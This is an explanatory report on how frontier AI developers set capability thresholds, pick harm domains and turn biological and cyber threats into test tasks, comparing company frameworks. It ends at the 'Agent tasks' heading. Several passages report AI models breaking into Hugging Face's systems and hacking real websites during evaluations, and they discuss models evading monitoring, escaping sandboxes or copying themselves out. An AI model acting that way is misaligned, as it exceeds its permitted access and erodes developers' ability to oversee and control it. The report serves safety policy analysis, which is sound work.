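# Which tasks count as dangerous or transformative AI capability, and who chooses them

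## How a test result becomes a safety obligation

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of what any current model can do, test their models for dangerous abilities. Many have also published frontier safety frameworks, policies in which they promise specific safeguards for specific model capabilities. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that trigger an obligation once a model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents this as an if-then commitment: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer must tighten security, control access and monitor use in real time.

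Some thresholds cover abilities that don't harm anyone directly. For example, a model that could do AI research unaided might make every other danger arrive sooner. Governments have also begun to write thresholds into law. In each case, someone has to decide what condition triggers the obligation.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer named Alder worries that criminals will use its next model to shut down hospitals. The harm domain, the class of danger for which a framework or law sets thresholds, is cyberattack. The worry is too vague to test, so Alder's staff write a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and what the AI would contribute. In theirs, a gang of three people with ordinary computing skills gets into a hospital's network, spreads from one machine to the others, then locks the patient records and demands money. Most such gangs fail at the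 spreading step, and the staff think the model could get them past it. They therefore set the capability threshold at the point where the model enables people with basic technical training to take over the network of a mid-sized hospital.

Nobody can try this on a real hospital, so Alder builds a mock network. Each exercise on it is a proxy task, a safe or cheap task used in place of the dangerous one. The forty exercises make up the task set, the collection of test tasks whose results are used as a measure of the capability. Alder also measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. It gives the exercises to two groups of volunteers and the model to only one of them. Before the tests, its engineers spend weeks on elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model through prompting, tools or further training, because a determined gang would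 do the same.

Alder has set its threshold at 20 exercises out of 40. That number reflects a risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm that a decision-maker is prepared to accept, even if nobody at Alder wrote it down. If the model solves 26 exercises, it has crossed the threshold, and Alder must vet its customers and watch for attacks before it can release the model. If the model solves 6 after serious elicitation, Alder can declare a rule-out, a finding that the model is below the threshold. A score of 17 is harder to interpret, since a little more elicitation might have added three. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several real developers applied heightened safeguards without confirming that a model had crossed a threshold, either because it had set off an early warning or because they could not exclude the possibility that further tests would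 show a crossing.

Now suppose the model scores 6 and Alder releases it. A gang uses it to imitate a hospital manager's voice on the telephone, a receptionist gives away a password, and the hospital loses its records. The score was accurate, but none of the forty exercises involved a telephone. This is a coverage gap, a dangerous or important ability that no task in the set measures.

### Six choices

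Alder, or somebody, had to make six choices to get from the fear to the safeguard.

1. Which harms get a threshold. Alder picked attacks on hospitals. It could have picked faked intimate images or unlawful surveillance, two risks that receive less emphasis in the published frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
2. Which threat model stands for the harm. A gang of three leads to one test and a hostile intelligence service to quite another. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, as a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows.
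3. Which test tasks stand for the threat model. Alder's forty exercises covered machines and left out receptionists.
4. What weight each task carries, and where the pass mark lies. Developers themselves find this hard: the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".
5. Who rules on the result. Usually the developer does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so that outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed a line. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from Oxford, adds the conflict of interest: a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below its own threshold.
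6. Who may change any of this. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

The later sections follow this order, and after the pass mark they also cover automated AI research, "transformative" AI and the law. Each choice limits the ones after it. If Alder sets a pass mark in the wrong place, critics can argue for a different number, but if it drops a harm at the start, they have no number to dispute.

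### Why capability serves as the trigger

Alder could have tied its safeguards to something other than test scores. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. There are four candidates for that quantity.

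| Trigger | A possible rule in the hospital case | When anyone can first apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Alder spends more than 10^25 operations on training | Before training starts |
| Capability | The model solves 20 of 40 exercises | Once there is a model to test |
| Estimated risk | Expected extra damage exceeds $100 million a year | Once there are test results and data on real attacks |
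| Observed outcome | Hospitals report attacks in which the model took part | After release |

Lawmakers have favoured training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and President Biden's executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10^26. The *California Report* lists several advantages of compute: developers can estimate it in advance, fairly authoritative methods exist for counting it, and data centre operators may be able to check the figure. But compute is only loosely related to danger, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that cost about $5.6 million to train and surpassed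 OpenAI's GPT-4o on several benchmarks.

A newer difficulty is that developers can now get better answers from a finished model by using more compute when they run it, a stage called inference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that inference compute has become more important relative to the first, largest phase of training. Yet every legal compute threshold that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined counts training alone. Alder might turn its 6 into a 20 by letting the model reason for longer, without adding to the training compute that the law counts. Researchers disagree on whether compute thresholds are worth having, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites papers for, against and in between. The most widely supported position is to use compute as an easy first filter, then look properly at whatever passes through it.

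Estimated risk is what people care about, and older industries regulate by it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two standards. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

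For AI misuse, Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. P is itself a product, because the attacker has to get through every step. Put invented numbers on Alder's gang. It gets into the network with probability 0.5, spreads with probability 0.4 and locks the records with probability 0.25, so P is 0.05. With 200 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the expected harm without AI is $100 million a year. Suppose the model raises the chance of spreading from 0.4 to 0.64, which brings P to 0.08, and also tempts more gangs to try, so that N rises to 300. Expected harm is now $240 million, and the model accounts for $140 million of it.

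Alder's exercises help estimate only one of these numbers, the chance of spreading, and they measure success on a mock network, not in a hospital. They don't show how many gangs will try or how much a locked hospital costs. The risk also depends on how Alder releases the model, so two models with the same score can carry very different risks. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for public access through the developer's servers. The factor falls below 1 when the developer screens users, and it can exceed 1 when anyone may download the model and strip out its protections.

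This is the case for using risk directly, but the data are weak. Anterola and colleagues start their cyber calculation from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their success probabilities, attack volumes and release factors as their own illustrative assumptions. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any figure. A risk threshold based on such weak data would look more exact than a capability threshold, and a developer who disliked the result could change it substantially by adjusting an assumption.

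Outcomes can serve as a trigger in two ways. In the first, the developer names in advance the results that must not happen, describes scenarios that would lead to them, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable a scenario. Meta took this route, and *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the frontier developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, treats it as a promising compromise. In practice it still ends in a capability test. The second way is to wait for events, such as a count of users or reports of incidents. Through incident reports, regulators can learn of harms that nobody thought to list, an advantage the *California Report* notes and no test suite can match. They would learn of the telephone trick this way, but only after the first hospital had gone down, so waiting for reports is poorly suited to harms that nobody can undo.

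Capability became the trigger mostly by elimination. The Frontier Model Forum calls it an effective compromise, closer to the hazard than compute and easier to measure than risk, but concedes that capability alone can miss how people will use a system after release. Ziosi and colleagues are more critical, writing that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the threat landscape around the model. The thresholds also suit some harms badly. Testing a model can't establish a violation of fundamental rights, for example, because that depends on who uses the model on whom. Using capability as the trigger therefore biases the first of the six choices toward harms that resemble a task somebody could complete.

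### From company policies to law

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Pistillo describes the core of the idea as "evaluation-gated scaling", in which a company defines in advance the abilities that would make further development or release too dangerous, and either adds protection or stops if tests find them. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They were to take input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", and the full text, reproduced in *New voluntary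 commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, also calls on each company to explain how it decided on its thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of them. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define risk tiers by model capabilities. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a writing group based largely in Beijing, recommended setting capability thresholds in advance wherever the consequences may be widespread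 and hard to reverse.

Companies promised in Seoul to explain their thresholds, but they have explained little. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues judged that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and "with limited justification".

### Technical work, or a decision about whom to protect

One view is that specialists should choose the tasks. Security engineers are better placed than voters or legislators to answer factual questions, such as at which step a gang fails or whether success on a mock network predicts success on a real one. The need for secrecy also favours specialists, because a detailed public list of the abilities that matter most for building a weapon would help someone who wanted to build one. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic shared its list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations, including a government safety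 institute.

The opposing view is that the same choice decides who deserves protection, and from which harms. Ziosi and colleagues note that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts are emphasized, which stakeholders are heard and how much risk counts as acceptable, all before anyone runs a test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that risk estimates themselves vary by stakeholder and culture, and that industry should not set tolerances alone. It cites a survey in which between 51 and 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. The survey is evidence of professional opinion and does not show what the people exposed to the risk think.

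The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, takes a position somewhere between the two. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists threat modelling and capability measurement as work for member companies, and says that acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit require "inclusive public discourse". This suggests a division of labour in which the public decides how much risk to accept and specialists build the tests.

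The hospital case gives some reason to doubt that the division holds. To calculate h, Alder's analysts need a unit of harm. Counting dollars gives a wealthy private clinic more weight than a poor rural one, while counting deaths may give almost no weight to a month of cancelled operations. The analysts must also choose the forty exercises in the task set, and each exercise on hospital networks leaves one fewer for software for stalking a former partner. These decisions look like engineering, and they come up long after any public discussion of tolerance would have ended. Still, this doesn't mean the public should pick the exercises. A choice can involve values and also require expertise that few people have, and societies often give such choices to specialists who answer to someone other than the company under test.

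## How developers choose which dangers get a threshold

A frontier safety framework starts from a short list of harm domains, each of which gets threat models, tests and a threshold. Dangers not on the list get only what the company's other policies provide. Developers write their own lists, which overlap a good deal but differ on cyberattack and mass manipulation.

### Five lists compared

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. Two cover people with basic technical training making known chemical or biological weapons, and well-funded teams making new ones. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them and AI systems that automate research. The three "tracked categories" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI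 self-improvement.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (an AI pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covers only cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a joint framework in July 2025 that draws red lines for cyberattack, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control over AI.

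| Harm domain | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meta, February 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass persuasion or manipulation | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not separately |
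| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | Yes | Under study | Yes | No | Yes |

Developers revise these documents often, and the Meta and Chinese columns show first editions. "Under study" marks areas that OpenAI calls research categories, for which it develops threat models and tests but sets no thresholds.

Only biological and chemical weapons appear in every column. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) reported wider agreement, with consensus emerging on three domains: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats, and "advanced autonomous behavior", which includes both misaligned AI and AI that improves itself. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three. The members it lists are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so this was a consensus among companies describing their own practice.

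Two companies with the same entry in the table may also mean different things by it. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's misalignment domain covers deliberate harm by an AI but not sloppy code or honest mistakes. In the best-known incident of summer 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz objects that the domain excludes most of what went wrong around that incident, which he judges to have been incidental damage.

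Listing a threat affects what a developer discloses as well as what it tests. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its listed threats every three to six months, and its policy requires it to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company used the second of these reports to disclose an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) related to chemical and biological weapons. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed the gap earlier. The policy doesn't require similar disclosure for harms that the Risk Reports don't cover.

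### OpenAI's five criteria, applied to two dangers

OpenAI publishes five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, and credits them in part to Meta's framework. It begins with a broad risk assessment that draws on internal research and, "where appropriate", on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. If OpenAI concludes that a capability poses a real risk of severe harm, it may make it a tracked category or a research category. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

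A tracked category has to meet all five criteria. The framework doesn't include a judgment for each criterion, but readers can roughly infer them from its text. Two possible candidates are a model that helps a person with basic training make a known biological weapon, and a model that a small group uses to shift the political opinions of millions of people.

1. Plausible: OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the AI to a severe harm. In the weapon case the model supplies missing know-how, the person makes and releases the agent, and thousands die. The path for persuasion is longer, since opinions have to shift, then a riot or a war has to follow, and only then do people die. Both paths are possible, so both candidates probably pass.
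2. Measurable: tests must closely track the potential for the severe harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests a model's knowledge at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. For persuasion, an experimenter can measure how far a conversation moves somebody's opinion, but it is much harder to show that such a shift predicts mass death. The weapon passes and persuasion is doubtful.
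3. Severe: there must be a plausible threat model that ends in harm of the defined size. The weapon passes easily. A manipulated election might kill nobody and do damage that has no price, so persuasion passes only if the story continues to a war or an economic collapse.
4. Net new: the outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, for that actor or at that cost. The weapon passes if a novice could not have made it then. Propaganda is ancient, which counts against persuasion, but in 2021 no small group could hold millions of individual conversations at once. The wording about scale and cost could therefore let persuasion in.
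5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people must feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to undo it. An epidemic qualifies. Opinions usually change slowly and opponents can argue back, so persuasion fails in the ordinary case, although it would pass if the manipulation installed a government that then abolished elections.

OpenAI explained that the framework concerns risks meeting "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria. The definition covers casualties and financial losses, but the usual complaint about mass persuasion is that it corrupts how people govern themselves, which neither measure captures.

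A developer can also stop tracking a severe danger partly because it is hard to test for. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to its research categories. OpenAI explained that anyone trying to build a bomb faces physical barriers, such as getting fissile material, and that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, so the company cannot fully study the threat outside a classified setting.

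By contrast, OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own tracked category in 2025, having previously treated it as part of a category called model autonomy. It argued that a hard-to-track acceleration of AI research is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. Faster research causes harm only indirectly, by producing new capabilities before the company can oversee them. Since OpenAI accepts indirect harm in this case, indirectness alone cannot justify excluding persuasion.

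In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the rewrite was urgent because of the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach Critical, the higher of the framework's two cybersecurity thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) added that most of the framework dates back to 2023. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level.

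The announced changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, not the five criteria. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses the same three tracked categories as before.

### Persuasion and manipulation

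OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion as a tracked category. When the company removed that category in April 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained the change somewhat differently, arguing that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It moved the subject to other parts of its safety work, which include a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

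A propaganda campaign depends on thousands of accounts, a target audience and a way of reaching it. A developer can't see any of these by testing a model before release. Investigators who watch how customers use the model have a better chance of spotting them.

But the move also changed who is bound, because a usage policy restricts customers while a threshold restricts the developer. If OpenAI's next model turned out to be several times more persuasive than the last, the persuasion policies it cites would not require the company to hold the model back until it had better safeguards. OpenAI could also have taken the milder option of making persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons. Research categories cover capabilities that fail the criteria but still have "the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm", and they commit the company to developing threat models and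 tests.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back, without a threshold, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks (cyberattack, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it.

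Google DeepMind made the opposite decision to OpenAI's five months later, in September 2025. It added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the expected result. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people and how to test for it. In effect, Google DeepMind claimed to have met the condition that a danger be measurable, at least well enough to begin.

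OpenAI's argument about monitoring works as an objection to this. A laboratory test can show that a model changes minds in conversation, but the damage depends on who uses it, on whom, and for how long, so a threshold based on the test might block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. Conversely, a critic could argue that Google DeepMind's threshold is too narrow because it requires severe harm in high-stakes settings. A model that slightly influenced hundreds of millions of people over years of ordinary conversation might never cross it.

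Google DeepMind and OpenAI seem to largely agree that manipulation is bad, but they disagree about whether developers can learn anything useful from testing for it before release. That is partly an empirical question, and the answer depends in part on how persuasive AI is. The companies also differ on what to do while the tests are poor. Google DeepMind set a provisional threshold, while OpenAI relied on other tools.

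### Anthropic and cyberattack

Anthropic's omission of cyberattack is more surprising, because every other list in the table includes it. The company's August 2026 Risk Report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The July policy that governs the report has no threshold for cyberattack either.

The reason, as Mowshowitz relays it, is that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. This fits Anthropic's use of "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". By that standard, locking the records of fifty hospitals would be terrible but not catastrophic. Anthropic also writes that it wants the policy to stay focused on the risks it prioritises most, and that it handles other concerns elsewhere.

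Anthropic does study cyberattacks elsewhere. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure uplift in speed, scale and depth. According to the report, the larger danger is that criminals can move faster and against more targets with fewer resources throughout an attack, not only that AI can find new software flaws. The lack of a threshold means that no stated level of cyber capability triggers a stated response under the policy, not that Anthropic ignores the problem or has no safeguards.

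Mowshowitz accepts the argument about severity in the abstract but still thinks Anthropic needs to deal with cyber risk in practice. OpenAI's framework gives two reasons to do so. First, a model that could find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software might lead directly to catastrophe by letting one actor attack military or industrial systems. Second, a model that could get past monitoring and sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run untrusted code, could undermine OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks.

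Anthropic's misalignment domain covers some of this second route. Two of the eight pathways in its Risk Report, an AI copying itself out of the company and an AI running secretly inside it, would take considerable hacking ability. However, the domain is about AI systems acting on their own initiative, so it would not cover a criminal or a foreign government that directs an obedient model against a power grid.

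Recent incidents make the omission harder to defend. Axios reported that Anthropic, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Mowshowitz reports 141,006 cases in which the AI had unintended access to the open internet during an evaluation, including three in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. None of these incidents was catastrophic in Anthropic's sense, so they do not refute the argument about severity. But they show that dangerous cyber behaviour can go unnoticed inside a careful developer, which is a reason to want scheduled tests and a duty to act on the results.

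OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows how listing a danger can change what a developer does. Once the company determined on 7 August 2026 that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities, it required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools and applied its strictest security rules to work on the model. A significant number of research jobs stayed on hold until they could meet those rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. Passages from the November system card, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), give the same rating to both models released that month. The August slowdown also had a separate cause, the Hugging Face incident. Still, OpenAI holds its strongest models to special rules because of their cyberattack capabilities, while another leading developer has no cyberattack threshold in the policy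 meant for its gravest risks.

### Gaps across twelve frameworks

Few frameworks describe good procedures for finding dangers the developer has missed. Disagreements about particular dangers would matter less if developers had such procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent.

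Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on known domains, such as weapons and cyberattack, and don't define a process for detecting new ones. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, because their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Even OpenAI's numerical definition is incomplete, because it states a size of harm but no probability. A reader cannot tell whether the company would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of thousands of deaths or only one in a million.

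These scores are based on companies' documents rather than their practice, so a company could score well while ignoring its promises, or badly because it didn't write down its diligent search for new dangers. The study also checks whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and its criteria come from an earlier proposal by a team that included one of the study's authors. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers look for emerging risks by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts from outside the current domains, which is some evidence of work that the scores would miss.

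The finding about unknown risks still matters, because a framework supports conclusions about safety only if its list of dangers is close to complete. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's eight pathways to sabotage. If a developer prepares for eight specific dangers, its success on them reveals little about a ninth. That success would be informative only if the developer had not prepared for those eight specifically, just as an exam tests students best with questions they haven't seen. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 revision, argues for making unknown dangers a threat category of their own. Such a category fits awkwardly into a system of capability thresholds, since nobody can write test tasks for a danger that nobody has thought of, but it could still commit a company to open-ended testing, with staff and a budget.

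### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum defends short lists by arguing that a few dangers need exceptional treatment. It says these dangers share four features: AI adds to the risk beyond what existing tools already pose, the harm is large, there is a credible path to it, and it is sudden or irreversible. A company can't learn to manage these dangers by trial and error, the way it learns to filter spam.

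Another argument for a short list is that it keeps developers focused. Each domain needs its own threat models, specialists and tests, and staff covering twenty domains will test each one less thoroughly. A long list might also weaken the consequences of crossing a threshold. Companies may agree to delay a release over the risk of a biological weapon, but if every harm could trigger a delay, they would probably write weaker thresholds or ignore the ones they had.

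The Forum adds that governments in different countries generally acknowledge these extreme risks, whereas culture may shape how people perceive other harms from AI. This is a sensible reason to start with biological weapons, but a general rule based on it would be biased against harms that some governments commit themselves, such as unlawful surveillance, because those will never gain the same agreement.

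How large a harm has to be is plainly a choice, and organisations have made it very differently.

| Source of the definition | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, safety policy | Existential threats or destabilised global systems, with no figure |
| OpenAI, safety framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars |
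| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, from a single incident |

The financial figures in OpenAI's two documents differ by a factor of at least a hundred. The gap reflects the documents' different purposes rather than any fact about AI. OpenAI uses one to manage the risks it considers most serious and the other to comply with the law. Anthropic's standard, the highest of all, excludes cyberattacks. If Anthropic used the figure from the UK register, it would find it much harder to conclude that AI-assisted attacks could not cost enough to qualify, because the threshold would be tens of billions of pounds.

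How a threshold counts harm matters as much as the number it sets. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs 100 million people $2,000 each over two years. Added together, the losses come to $200 billion, which is large enough for OpenAI's safety framework. Under the single-incident rule in OpenAI's compliance document, the same fraud might count as 100 million separate events, each far below $1 billion. A rule that gives priority to sudden harms similarly ranks a disaster that kills 5,000 people in a day above one that kills 50,000 over ten years.

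The charge that "measurable" is a value choice needs some qualification. It is reasonable to require that a capability threshold be measurable, because one without a test can't trigger anything. But tests exist where someone has funded them, and a company that sets thresholds only for measurable dangers will keep spending on the ones it already measures. For example, the research threshold in Anthropic's policy covers fast progress in energy, robotics and weapons development as well as in AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. The Forum's four features do not include measurability.

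The argument for a short list is strongest for biological weapons, where the harm is severe and irreversible and usable tests exist. It is weaker as a reason for leaving a danger out, because it conflates whether a harm is serious enough to govern with whether anyone can test for it yet. A developer could decide these separately. If a danger is serious but cannot yet be tested for, the developer could start a research programme, set a deadline for producing a test, and use a provisional trigger such as incident reports. OpenAI already does part of this for nuclear weapons and could do the same for persuasion.

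## How biological and cyber threats are turned into test tasks

Once a developer lists a danger, someone has to turn it into tasks that a model can attempt under supervision. In biology, nearly all of these are proxy tasks, because testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. In cybersecurity, testers can attack real software on their own machines, so the test is much closer to a real attack. In both fields, the wording of the threshold largely determines which tasks count as evidence.

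### The attacker that biological thresholds assume

Most biological thresholds assume an attacker with little training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the frameworks of six companies and finds that they use slight variations on one standard, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to get, make or use a biological weapon, beyond what they could do with other resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". The idea is that lack of expertise stops most people who might want such a weapon, and a model could supply that expertise.

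The standard leaves much undefined, including who the attacker is. In May 2025, OpenAI's threshold referred to anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google DeepMind's referred to a "low-resourced actor", which describes the attacker's budget rather than their education. Amazon's required that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy the weapon, which is harder than succeeding once. Testers using these three thresholds would recruit different volunteers and count different results as success.

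The Frontier Model Forum concedes that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so developers must use their own judgment. They also choose what to compare the model with. In 2025 OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available when they tested. For example, if 4 percent of novices succeeded at a task with the tools of 2021, 10 percent with AI models that were already public, and 12 percent with a new model, the new model would triple the success rate compared with the 2021 tools but raise it by only a fifth compared with the public models.

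Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that used the second kind of comparison to test Beam, a model the AI developer was preparing to release. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with one group using Beam and the other using Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Graders scored the plans on 14 points, and the Beam group did worse. This is relevant evidence about what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with an ordinary internet search. And if every developer compared its model with the previous one, many small increases could add up without any developer crossing a threshold.

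### Stages of the work and their stand-ins

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test bottlenecks, the stages at which an attacker would probably get stuck. It also lists which kinds of test suit which stages. The table follows that list and adds examples from the tests that developers use.

| Stage | Usual stand-in | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Forming and judging ideas | Biosecurity experts question the model and assess its proposals | Whether the ideas would work |
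| Getting materials and equipment | Planning exercises, and tests of whether an order would pass a DNA seller's screening | A real purchase, and the chance of getting caught |
| Making the agent | Virology questions, design tasks, and laboratory work with harmless material | Work on the dangerous agent itself |
| Release | Written plans, made with and without the model | Any physical trial |

Testers can get fairly close to the third stage, since much of the technique is the same for a harmless virus as for a dangerous one. They can't get close to the last stage because nobody will try out a plan for releasing a pathogen, so a grader's mark for a written plan is only an opinion.

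Even good tests of each stage do not measure the work of joining the stages. In the formula for expected harm, the attacker's overall chance of success is unknown if any step is unmeasured. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, recommend that test designers pick tasks from a single route to harm so that the results can be combined. Their three tasks follow such a route, though they acknowledge not covering all of it.

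Developers test these stages mainly with knowledge questions, agent tasks and uplift trials. The model works alone in the first two, while in uplift trials people work with its help.

### Knowledge questions

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Experts who took it averaged 22.1 percent. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the test report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic reports that the model scored 47 percent and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4 percent. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

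Such tests are cheap, quick to repeat and easy to score. A model that can't answer the questions that come up in virology work probably can't guide a novice through that work, so a low score gives the developer good grounds to rule out that capability. A high score is harder to interpret. It shows that the model can correctly answer questions that an expert has phrased in technical language, with the relevant details included, but a novice might not know what to ask and might not notice a wrong answer.

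Anthropic treats a score at or above the expert average as a sign of notable capability. All the recent models it reports score well above that average, so reaching it no longer distinguishes one model from another and at most indicates that the company needs other evidence.

### Agent tasks

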